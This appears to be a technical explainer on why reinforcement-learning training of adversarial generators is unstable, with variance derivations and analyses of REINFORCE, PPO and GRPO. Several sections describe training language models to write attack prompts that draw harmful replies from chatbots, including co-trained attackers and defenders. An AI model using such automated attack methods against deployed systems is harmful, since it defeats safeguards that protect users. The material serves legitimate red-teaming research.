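# Why policy gradient training of adversarial generators is unstable: gradient variance and mode collapse

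## Training a generator by reward against an opponent

An adversarial generator is a model trained to produce inputs on which another model does badly, such as attack prompts for a chatbot, shoves against a simulated robot, mazes for a navigation program, or fake text for a detector of fakes. Researchers build these generators to find the other model's weaknesses or to give it hard material to practise on. They usually train the generator by reinforcement learning, in which it tries outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts its probabilities toward the outputs that received higher rewards. This training often goes wrong, in several ways that look alike on a plot of reward against time.

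In each round of training, the generator samples an output and the opponent, the model under attack, responds to it. For example, a chatbot answers a prompt, or a robot falls or stays up. A judge then turns the response into a number. The judge may be a classifier, another language model, or the opponent's own score with the sign flipped. A training algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The opponent can stay frozen, which makes this ordinary reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. It can also be trained on its failures, in which case each model's updates change the problem the other has to solve.

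### Four examples

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained a policy (a rule that assigns probabilities to actions) to push simulated robots off balance, for instance by applying a force to the foot of a one-legged hopper. At every time step, the pushing policy receives the negative of the robot controller's reward. The pushing policy and the controller take turns learning, and each stays fixed while the other learns.

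A generator can also create the environments in which another model trains. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used a generator to lay out mazes for a student to navigate. A generator rewarded whenever the student fails can wall off the goal, so they added a second student and rewarded the generator with the difference between the two students' scores. Both students score the same on an impossible maze, so the generator gets no reward for making one.

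*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) trains a text generator against a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a sequence is real rather than machine-generated. The generator receives that probability as its reward, and the discriminator trains on newly generated sequences.

Language models that write test attacks are the newest of the four. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained one model to write questions that drew offensive replies from a frozen 280-billion-parameter chatbot, using a classifier to judge the replies. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also trained the defender, switching between attacker and defender every ten steps and using a third language model to score the replies.

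### Why a policy gradient

The more direct way to improve a generator is to compute how the judge's score changes with a small change in each number of the output, and to pass that derivative back into the generator. Image generators learn this way. Yu and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for text because the vocabulary is a list of separate items, so a slight change to a word usually doesn't produce another word.

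The opponent and the judge are a second obstacle because gradients often can't be computed through them. Perez and colleagues wanted a method that would work with any chatbot and any test, including a short program that looks for a social security number in the reply. Such a program has no useful derivative. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model whose internals outsiders cannot access.

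A policy gradient avoids both obstacles. It needs sampled outputs, a reward for each, and the derivative of the generator's own log-probabilities, which is always available. However, a single number per output replaces all the information that a derivative through the opponent would provide. The reward can show that an attack worked, but not which part of the attack made it succeed.

### The gradient estimate and its variants

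Write $\theta$ for the generator's parameters, $\pi_\theta(x)$ for the probability that it produces output $x$, and $R(x)$ for the reward that $x$ earns against the current opponent. The generator's objective is its expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x)]$, where the expectation runs over outputs that the generator itself samples. The derivation, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives for whole sequences of actions, multiplies and divides by $\pi_\theta(x)$:

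$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_x R(x)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)=\sum_x \pi_\theta(x)\,R(x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_\theta(x)}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ collects the derivatives with respect to all the parameters, and the vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)$ is the score of $x$: the direction in parameter space that makes $x$ more probable. The opponent appears only inside $R(x)$, as a number. An average over $N$ samples $x_1,\dots,x_N$ then estimates the expectation:

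$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_i),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\hat g,$$

with $\eta$ the learning rate, or step size. This is REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. When $x$ is a text, $\log\pi_\theta(x)$ is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token in a successful attack gets the same credit, deserved or not. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by finishing each partial sentence several times at random and crediting a token with the average score of the completions.

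**Baseline and advantage.** The algorithm can subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward to reduce noise in the gradient estimate, often by a great deal. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output, the expected gradient stays the same, because the scores average to zero under the generator's own distribution. Take a generator with one parameter that picks attack A or attack B with probability one half each, where A always has reward 1 and B always has reward 0. Under the usual logistic parameterization, the score is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. Without a baseline, a single sample gives an estimate of 0.5 or 0, and the true gradient is their mean, 0.25. With $b=0.5$, A gives $0.5\times0.5$ and B gives $(-0.5)\times(-0.5)$, so every sample gives exactly 0.25. In real problems, some noise remains. The difference $R(x)-b$ is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an output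 did than expected.

**PPO.** Proximal policy optimization reuses one batch of samples for several gradient steps, which could carry the generator far from the version that produced the batch. Let $\rho=\pi_\theta(x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(x)$ be the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, and $A$ its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

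where "clip" cuts $\rho$ off at the two limits. With the common setting $\varepsilon=0.2$, an output with positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20 percent, and an output with negative advantage brings none once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. Clipping takes away the incentive to move further. It does not forbid the move. For language models the ratio applies token by token.

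**GRPO.** Group relative policy optimization gets its baseline from comparison. The generator writes $G$ outputs for the same prompt, and output $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If 4 attacks in a group of 16 succeed, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

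Most implementations for language models also include a KL penalty, which grows as the generator's distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the generator before training. Perez and colleagues added one to stop their generator from collapsing onto a single high-reward question.

### The game between the two learners

When the opponent also learns, the terms of game theory are useful. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, as when Pinto and colleagues give the two players rewards $r$ and $-r$. Many working systems are not zero-sum. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' system, for instance, the defender also earns reward for helpful answers to harmless requests, since otherwise it could win by refusing everything.

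A player using a pure strategy makes the same choice every time, while one using a mixed strategy randomizes. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent. For example, paper is the best response to a player who always shows rock. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly mixed, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has only one, in which both players choose each option a third of the time.

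In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium also fixes what each side can guarantee itself. Pinto and colleagues rely on this property for their robots. In symbols,

$$\max_{c}\,\min_{p}\,V(c,p)\;=\;\min_{p}\,\max_{c}\,V(c,p),$$

where $V(c,p)$ is the expected reward of controller $c$ when it faces pushing policy $p$. It makes no difference who commits first. Exact methods for finding such a pair cost time exponential in the number of actions, so they alternate policy updates and aim for the equilibrium without ever computing it.

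Reward alone does not measure how close a pair of policies is to equilibrium. Murphy gives the standard measure, exploitability, which is half the difference between what player 1 would earn by best-responding to player 2's current policy and what player 1 would earn by keeping its own policy while player 2 best-responded to it. In a zero-sum game, exploitability is zero exactly when the policies are in equilibrium. Computing it requires training a new best response for each player, which can be as hard as the original problem.

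The formula for $\nabla_\theta J$ treats $R(x)$ as fixed, so it is correct only for the current opponent. The opponent is part of the generator's environment, and each update to the opponent changes $R(x)$.

### Four ways for training to fail

The gradient estimate $\hat g$ is right on average but can be far off in any one batch. This makes the reward curve jagged, and runs with different random seeds end in different places. Larger batches smooth the curve. The problem also occurs without an opponent. Pinto and colleagues remark that on hard control tasks, such as a simulated two-legged walker, only a small fraction of ordinary training runs produce a stable gait. They trained 50 policies per task with different seeds to account for this variation.

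In **cycling**, each side keeps adapting to the other's current behaviour, and neither makes lasting progress. On the plot, one side's reward rises while the other's falls, then the pattern reverses, repeatedly. This can happen without sampling noise. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players who take turns switching to the best response will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever.

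A fluctuating reward curve is weak evidence of cycling. In the co-training run that Bullwinkel and colleagues plot, the attacker's and defender's rewards fluctuate and settle only after about 500 steps, which could equally mean that both are improving against each other. Testing each player against saved earlier opponents would help distinguish the two cases, because a cycling player loses again to opponents it once beat. The curve can also become unstable when one player learns faster than the other. When Yu and colleagues updated their generator many times for each discriminator update, it improved quickly at first, but training then became unstable because the undertrained discriminator gave misleading rewards.

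The training signal fades when one side wins or loses so consistently that all its samples earn the same maximum or minimum reward. With no differences between samples to learn from, its gradient shrinks toward zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both models start untrained, the defender comes to dominate, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. In robotics, the adversary tends to get ahead instead. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the pushing policy can converge faster than the controller, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training.

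A flat reward curve is also ambiguous. It can mean that the two players have reached equilibrium, or that a learner is stuck and could still earn more reward. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied the two-student scheme to a car-racing game, and one student fell behind early and never recovered. After 5 million steps it still could not drive simple round tracks that the other student, trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks, handled easily.

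In **narrowing**, the generator settles on a few kinds of output although others would also earn reward. This failure is the hardest to see in a reward curve because the curve still rises, so detecting it requires a separate measure of variety. In experiments by Perez and colleagues, the most successful attacker drew offensive replies more than 40 percent of the time, up from 3.7 percent for questions from an untrained model, and 78 percent of its questions contained the same word. The chatbot it attacked was frozen, so cycling cannot have been the cause.

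The clearest evidence that lost signal and narrowing can occur separately comes from three runs in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), which trained an attacker with GRPO against a defender that also learned. The reward was 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, so a group of 16 attacks with identical outcomes provided no training signal. At the start, only 39 percent of groups provided a signal, but the attacks had not become less varied. After the first updates, the average distance between attacks on the same target behaviour was at or above its untrained level in all three runs, and in one it briefly reached 1.66 times that level. By the end, 89 percent of groups provided a signal and the median success rate in training had risen from about 4 to 40 percent, but the distance between attacks had fallen to between 61 and 63 percent of its starting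 level.

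## How gradient noise grows with dimension, length and rare success

Each update rests on a small batch of outputs, and a small batch can easily point the generator in a poor direction. How often this happens depends on how widely the estimates from single outputs scatter. Write $s(x)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)$ for the score, so that one output contributes $g=R(x)\,s(x)$. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, define the variance of such a vector as the sum of the variances of its components, which equals its expected squared distance from its mean. Multiplying out the square gives

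$$\mathrm{Var}(g)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x)^2\,\|s(x)\|^2\big]-\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat g)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{N}.$$

The variance of the gradient estimate depends on the square of the reward, including any part that is the same for every output. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, includes an example in which the reward is 100 for every sample. The true gradient is then zero, so the estimate is pure noise.

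The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the squared length of the true gradient divided by $\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)$. When the SNR is 1, the typical error in the gradient estimate is as large as the true gradient. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the curvature of the expected reward is at most 1 and the step size is 1, an update raises the expected reward by at least $\tfrac12\|\nabla J\|^2(1-1/\mathrm{SNR})$ on average. This bound guarantees no improvement once the SNR falls to 1. If we repeat the calculation with an adjustable step size, the best step is $\mathrm{SNR}/(1+\mathrm{SNR})$ times the noise-free one, and the guaranteed gain shrinks by the same factor. A generator with noisy gradient estimates therefore has to learn slowly or risk updates that lower its reward.

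### A Gaussian generator in $d$ dimensions

One case is simple enough to solve completely. Suppose an adversary chooses $d$ numbers, such as the components of the forces it applies to a robot, by adding normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a learned mean $\theta$. Its policy is $\mathcal N(\theta,\sigma^2 I)$. Let the reward be linear, $R(x)=w\cdot x$, with a vector $w$ that the generator doesn't know. The expected reward is $w\cdot\theta$, so the true gradient is $w$. Writing the sampled output as $x=\theta+\sigma z$, with $z$ standard normal, makes the score $(x-\theta)/\sigma^2=z/\sigma$, and

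$$g=\frac{w\cdot\theta}{\sigma}\,z+(w\cdot z)\,z.$$

The first part is the average reward times a random direction, so it has mean zero and carries no information. The second part has mean $w$.

The expected squared length of $g$ has three pieces. The first part contributes $(w\cdot\theta)^2d/\sigma^2$, because $\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2=d$. The cross term contains only odd powers of $z$ and averages to zero. For the last piece, rotate the axes so that $w$ lies along the first one. Then $\mathbb{E}[z_1^2(z_1^2+\dots+z_d^2)]=3+(d-1)=d+2$, which gives $\|w\|^2(d+2)$. Subtracting the squared mean, $\|w\|^2$, leaves

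$$\mathrm{Var}(g)=\frac{(w\cdot\theta)^2\,d}{\sigma^2}+\|w\|^2(d+1).$$

A perfect baseline, $b=w\cdot\theta$, removes the first term. The second term stays, so $N$ samples have a signal-to-noise ratio of $N/(d+1)$, and the generator needs $d+1$ samples to reach a ratio of one. For $w\cdot\theta=10$, $\sigma=1$ and $\|w\|=1$, the variances are:

| Dimensions | No baseline | Perfect baseline |
|---|---|---|
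| 2 | 203 | 3 |
| 169 | 17,070 | 170 |

Because $\|w\|=1$, these figures are also the numbers of samples needed for a ratio of one. With 16 samples, 169 dimensions (one for each square in a 13-by-13 maze) and a perfect baseline, the ratio is 0.094. The estimate then typically points about 73 degrees away from the true gradient, and the best step is about 9 percent as long as it would be without noise.

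The first term also grows as $\sigma$ shrinks, because a nearly deterministic generator has large scores, which amplify any error in the baseline. Variance grows even faster with dimension if every dimension adds to the reward. With $w$ all ones and a mean of ½ in each dimension, the average reward is $d/2$, and without a baseline the variance per parameter grows as $d^2$. The survey finds the same quadratic growth for the gradient with respect to $\sigma$.

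A neural network can still learn this way when $d$, its number of weights, is large. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated humanoid to walk by applying this estimator to network weights, adding Gaussian noise to all of them at once. They argue that difficulty depends on the intrinsic dimension of the problem rather than the parameter count. The Gaussian case supports them. Along $w$ itself, the estimate has mean $\|w\|$ and variance $2\|w\|^2$ in any number of dimensions. The variance that grows with $d$ is all in directions perpendicular to $w$, where a linear reward is flat. Noise in those directions does harm only if the reward curves there.

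### One reward for many tokens

Noise also grows with length because every token in a text shares one reward. The text's score is the sum $s=\sum_{t=1}^T s_t$ of its tokens' scores. Each token's score averages to zero given the earlier tokens, and Keane and Gao use this to show that the cross terms between different steps also average to zero. So $\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$ is the sum of the $T$ terms $\mathbb{E}\|s_t\|^2$, and it grows in proportion to length if the tokens' scores are similar in size.

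Extending the earlier choice between attack A and attack B shows how a shared reward adds noise. Suppose the generator makes $T$ such choices, each with its own parameter and even odds, and only the first determines whether the attack succeeds. With a baseline of 0.5, the gradient estimate for the first parameter is still exactly 0.25 in every sample. The estimate for each other parameter is $+0.25$ or $-0.25$ at random, even though its choice had no effect on success. Each of these parameters adds a variance of 1/16, which equals the whole squared signal, so the ratio of squared signal to variance for one sample is $1/(T-1)$. With 300 choices, it takes 299 samples to reach a ratio of one.

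In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question from a language model with 7 billion parameters. They computed each answer's gradient for attention weights in the last layer and measured its distance from the average gradient. The squared distance grew in proportion to the answer's length. Their derivation of this growth ignores correlations between tokens, which may not be zero when a shared reward multiplies all the scores, so the measurement is better evidence than the derivation. The original form of GRPO divides each output's contribution by its length, but if all outputs are equally long, this shrinks the signal and the noise equally, so their ratio does not change.

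Conversations with several turns add to the difficulty because the chance of success changes along the way. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, trained agents to answer questions by searching over several turns. GRPO uses a single baseline for the whole exchange, and the gap between that baseline and the expected reward at each point widened as they allowed more turns. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO's reward sometimes collapsed abruptly, while PPO, which learned a baseline for each state, stayed stable. Average test scores varied by ±3.6 points across three seeds for GRPO and ±1.5 for PPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, however, they varied by ±1.5 for GRPO and ±1.8 for PPO. Longer interactions plausibly destabilize GRPO through gradient noise, but these runs also differ in algorithm, and GRPO's scores varied more than PPO's only with the larger model.

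### Noise from the opponent and the judge

The generator's own sampling is only one source of noise. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) split the gradient's variance into three terms. They used the law of total variance, which divides a variance into the spread between group averages and the average spread within groups. The state term comes from visiting only some of the possible situations, the action term from trying only one action in each, and the trajectory term from following only one of the possible continuations.

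Experiments on simulated control tasks measured the action, trajectory and state terms of the gradient variance. For a point moving in a plane, the action term was by far the largest without a baseline. With a state-dependent baseline, the trajectory term was much larger than the action term. On a humanoid, the trajectory term also dominated with plain returns, and the state term was small.

For a generator of attack prompts, the state is the objective $q$ (the behaviour that the attack should elicit), the action is the attack $x$, and the rest of the trajectory consists of the opponent's reply $y$ and the judge's rating $r$. Applying the law once more separates the reply from the rating. With a baseline $b$ that may depend on the objective,

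$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Var}(g)={}&\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_q\big(\nabla_\theta J_q\big)}_{\text{objective}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{x\mid q}\big((\mathbb{E}[r\mid q,x]-b)\,s\big)\Big]}_{\text{attack}}\\&+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\|s\|^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\mid q,x}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid q,x,y]\big)\Big]}_{\text{reply}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\|s\|^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r\mid q,x,y)\Big]}_{\text{judge}}.\end{aligned}$$

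*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) conditions on one agent's own action to find how much noise the other agents' sampled actions add to that agent's gradient.

The squared score multiplies both the reply term and the judge term, so these also grow with dimension and length. The baseline appears only in the attack term, so it cannot reduce the other two. In the Gaussian example, random judge errors with variance $v$ add $vd/\sigma^2$ to the gradient variance. If those errors vary as much as the reward, the gradient variance in 169 dimensions rises from 170 to 339, even with a perfect baseline.

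A randomly sampled reply can add more noise than that. Suppose attack A succeeds 60 percent of the time, attack B succeeds 40 percent of the time, and the generator chooses them equally often. The true gradient is 0.05. With a baseline of 0.5, a single outcome gives an estimate of $+0.25$ or $-0.25$, and the variance is 0.06, so the generator needs 24 samples for a signal-to-noise ratio of one. If the reward were the attack's success probability instead of a single outcome, every sample would give exactly 0.05, so all of the noise in this example comes from the defender's random replies. Tava avoided nearly all of this noise by having the defender always choose its most probable next token, so that the same attack draws essentially the same reply.

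Comparing outputs within a group does little to reduce judge errors. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models these errors as independent normal noise added to the true rewards and finds that each output keeps its own error minus the group's average error. In a group of 16, that leaves 15/16 of the error variance. If an output's true reward lies one standard deviation from the group mean, and the judge's errors are as large as that standard deviation, the output's advantage has the wrong sign about 15 percent of the time. Outputs closer to the mean get the wrong sign more often. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can amplify judge errors. If 16 attacks are equally bad but a graded judge rates them slightly differently, GRPO scales those accidental differences up to the size of real ones.

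### When success is rare

Many attack generators receive a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the success probability is $p$, the reward has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Relative to the squared mean, the variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{(\mathbb{E}R)^2}=\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2}=\frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is 1 when half the attacks succeed and 999 when one in a thousand does.

The gradient also shrinks as success becomes rare. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes it as $\nabla_\theta p=p(1-p)(\nabla_S-\nabla_F)$, where $\nabla_S$ and $\nabla_F$ are the average scores of successful and failed outputs. If the difference between those averages stays about the same, the squared gradient falls in proportion to $p^2$, but the noise falls only in proportion to $p$. The ratio of squared gradient to noise therefore falls in proportion to $p$.

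Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit of $4Np(1-p)$ on the signal-to-noise ratio when $p$ is below 1/4 or above 3/4. They later attached a notice to their paper that they were investigating an unspecified issue in it, but a direct calculation with the true success rate as the baseline supports the limit. It gives

$$\mathrm{SNR}\le\frac{N\,p(1-p)}{(1-2p)^2},$$

which is at most $4Np(1-p)$ in the same range. The ratio reaches this ceiling only if all successful outputs share one score and all failed outputs share another, because any variation within either set adds noise. At $p=0.042$, the generator needs at least 21 samples for a ratio of one, and at $p=0.001$ it needs about 1,000. Those are minimum numbers, and high dimension or great length raises them.

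GRPO also loses every group without mixed outcomes. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, give the probability of a mixed group of size $G$ as $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$:

| Success rate | Relative variance | Mixed, group of 8 | Mixed, group of 16 | Mixed, group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.042 | 22.8 | 29% | 50% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
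| 0.401 | 1.5 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The success rates 0.042 and 0.401 are Tava's medians for the start and end of attacker training. With 16 samples per group, the formula predicts that 50 percent of groups carry a signal at the start and nearly all do at the end. The measured shares were 39 and 89 percent.

Differences in difficulty between attack objectives would explain the gap. *PATS* (2026) shows that the probability of a mixed group is a concave function of $p$, so its average over easy and hard objectives is always lower than the probability at the average success rate. Suppose that at the start, attacks never succeeded on 45 of the 96 training objectives and succeeded 7.9 percent of the time on the other 51. The average success rate would be 4.2 percent, and 39 percent of groups would be mixed. At the end, 89 percent of groups would be mixed if attacks never succeeded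 on 11 objectives and had an average success rate of 45 percent on the rest.

These splits are only illustrations, but some inequality between objectives is hard to avoid. A group's 16 attacks are independent draws from the same generator for the same objective, so the formula holds exactly for each objective. Only differences between objectives, or the pooling of several updates and runs into one figure, can lower the share. Other training data show such differences directly. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, and one model failed all 50 times on 34 percent of the problems, while a larger one did so on 25.8 percent. Ellison and colleagues found that only 37 to 53 percent of groups were mixed under ordinary GRPO, using groups of 8 on mathematics and logic problems.

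Even a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, may carry little information. At a uniform success rate of 4.2 percent, about 71 percent of the mixed groups of 16 contain exactly one success, so the update depends on the particulars of that one attack. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO's update for one prompt is the difference between the average scores of successes and failures, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This standard deviation is 0.24 for one success in 16 and 0.5 for an even split.

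A lone success, however, gets a large weight in the update. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates an advantage of 3.87 for it, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group, and warns that the amplified success may be a lucky guess. The same problem arises for an attack generator when the judge counts a failed attack as a success.

### A shortcut that assumes away the gradient

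A common formula replaces the variance calculations above with one product:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g)\approx\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2\cdot\mathrm{Var}(R).$$

Salimans and colleagues use it as an approximation for hard problems with a good baseline, where the reward correlates only weakly with any single action. Jiang and colleagues state it as an exact lemma. Their proof treats the score and the reward as independent in a given state. But the gradient is the covariance between reward and score, as the 2019 survey points out, so independence gives

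$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}[R\,s]=\mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[s]=0.$$

Under the lemma's assumption, the generator has nothing to learn. Jiang and colleagues also state the lemma for any baseline, although the last step of the proof requires the baseline to equal the mean reward. Subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change $\mathrm{Var}(R)$, so the formula implies that no baseline reduces the gradient variance. In the 169-dimensional Gaussian example, the formula gives a variance of 169, but the variance without a baseline is 17,070.

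With a perfect baseline, the product is much more accurate in that example. It gives $d\|w\|^2$ instead of the correct $(d+1)\|w\|^2$, an error of less than 1 percent in 169 dimensions and of a third in two. It fails badly when one choice determines the outcome. Suppose attack A always works and attack B never does. If the generator chooses each equally often, the product is 0.0625, but the true variance with the baseline is zero. If it chooses A only 4.2 percent of the time, the product is too small by a factor of 21, because improbable outputs have large scores and the only rewarded output here is improbable. The product therefore understates the noise in a situation that untrained attackers often face.

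The formula is still useful for rough comparisons. It correctly implies that noise grows about in proportion to length when no single token has much influence on the reward, which is how Salimans and colleagues use it. It is also close to the true value when the opponent's random replies mostly decide the outcome. For the attacks that succeed 60 and 40 percent of the time, it gives 0.0625, and the true value is 0.06. The product of the mean squared score and the error variance is exact for judge errors whose size doesn't depend on the attack.

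## Methods that reduce gradient noise and what they achieve

An attack generator's gradient noise comes from four sources: the choice of objectives, the sampled attacks, the opponent's replies and the judge's errors. A larger batch reduces the noise from all four if it also covers more objectives. Most other remedies act on only one source, so their value depends on how much noise that source contributes.

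### The baseline with the lowest variance

A baseline acts on the noise from sampled attacks. With baseline $b$, the variance is $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2\|s\|^2]-\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2$, which is quadratic in $b$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best constant, and completing the square gives the cost of using another one:

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2},\qquad \mathrm{Var}_b-\mathrm{Var}_{b^*}=\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2\,(b-b^*)^2.$$

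So $b^*$ is an average reward in which outputs with large scores count more. In the linear Gaussian example it equals the mean reward, but it can differ greatly from the mean when success is rare. Suppose a generator picks attack A, which always works, 4.2 percent of the time, and otherwise picks attack B, which never works. The true gradient is then 0.040.

| Baseline | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Variance |
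|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.958 | 0 | 0.0369 |
| Mean reward, 0.042 | 0.918 | 0.002 | 0.0338 |
| $b^*$, 0.958 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |

Using the mean reward as the baseline removes less than a tenth of the variance, while $b^*$ removes all of it. The difference is this large only because there are two possible outputs. But whenever the successful attacks are also the unlikely ones, they tend to have large scores, and the best baseline is higher than the mean reward.

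The formula also shows that if $b^*$ is positive, any baseline above $2b^*$ is worse than none. Jiang and colleagues warn that GRPO's single baseline for a whole conversation can be that far from $b^*$ in extreme cases.

Few systems compute $b^*$, because obtaining the squared score of each output takes a lot of computation. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) explains that systems usually ignore the scores and estimate the expected reward instead. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to make that estimate, and GRPO averages the rewards of a group of outputs.

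Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, found a substitute for the squared score that takes little compute. For a token $y$ it is $1-2\pi(y)+\sum_v\pi(v)^2$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and it is near zero when the model is almost certain of the token. At each token position, their baseline is the group's average reward, with each output weighted by the sum of this quantity over its tokens so far. They tested it on mathematics problems with 16 answers each. With group-mean baselines, an 8-billion-parameter model learned for hundreds of steps before its gradients suddenly grew and its accuracy fell. The weighted baseline prevented this. With it, the best score on AIME 2025, a competition test, was 30.3 percent, against 25.3 for GRPO. Groups of 4 answers did about as well as groups of 32 and used two-thirds fewer tokens.

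Part of that stability may have another source. Each output's own reward enters the weighted average. If $w_i$ is output $i$'s share of the total weight and $b_{-i}$ is the weighted average of the others, the advantage is

$$R_i-\hat b=(1-w_i)(R_i-b_{-i}).$$

The method therefore also shrinks the updates from outputs with large scores. Li and colleagues call the resulting bias negligible, but in a group of 4, an output with half the group's total weight loses half its advantage.

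### The group mean and the division by the standard deviation

When the baseline is a plain mean, each output's reward has the same weight, $1/G$, so including an output's own reward only rescales the update by $(G-1)/G$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* uses this identity to show that GRPO's mean is equivalent to the baseline of REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO compares each output with the average of the others and is unbiased. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, accordingly calls the difference between the two baselines modest.

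Estimating the baseline from a few outputs adds noise. In a group of $G$ outputs, the mean of $G-1$ rewards has variance $\mathrm{Var}(R)/(G-1)$, which raises the remaining gradient variance by a fraction of roughly $1/(G-1)$, or about 7 percent for a group of 16 and 33 percent for a group of 4.

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes a method that samples one output per prompt and subtracts the average reward of the whole batch. This lets a batch of the same size cover more objectives, but it works poorly when objectives differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed 80 percent of the time on half the objectives and never on the rest. The rewards then have an average variance of 0.08 around each objective's own mean but 0.24 around the batch mean.

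In an ablation from the same work, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to use tools without a baseline reached a mean accuracy of 9.8 percent and stopped calling its tools. With the batch mean subtracted from the rewards, it reached 36.2 percent. Without a baseline, outputs with reward 0 contribute nothing to the update, so the model learns only from successes. For samples from the current model, the updates with and without the baseline point in the same direction on average, so noise probably caused the difference. The asynchronous training may also have contributed, because some samples came from slightly older versions of the model.

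GRPO's division by the standard deviation does a different job. Within one prompt, it scales signal and noise together. Across prompts, it changes the weights. With rewards of 0 and 1 and large groups, the expected update becomes

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big),$$

so GRPO no longer maximizes the average success rate. An objective with 4.2 percent success gets 2.5 times the weight of one with 50 percent. Objectives with rare success also have the noisiest gradients, so the division can make the combined update noisier.

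Several recent systems leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) omits it because the standard deviations of different groups can differ by orders of magnitude when rewards are graded, so dividing by them gives uninformative groups too much weight. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) omits it as "recent practice". *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead and reports only a marginal gain. The choice may matter little in short runs. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with a billion parameters trained for 80 steps reached an accuracy of 0.526 with standard GRPO. Without the division and the length normalization, it reached 0.529 and 0.544 with two different seeds, an average gain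 no larger than the difference between the seeds.

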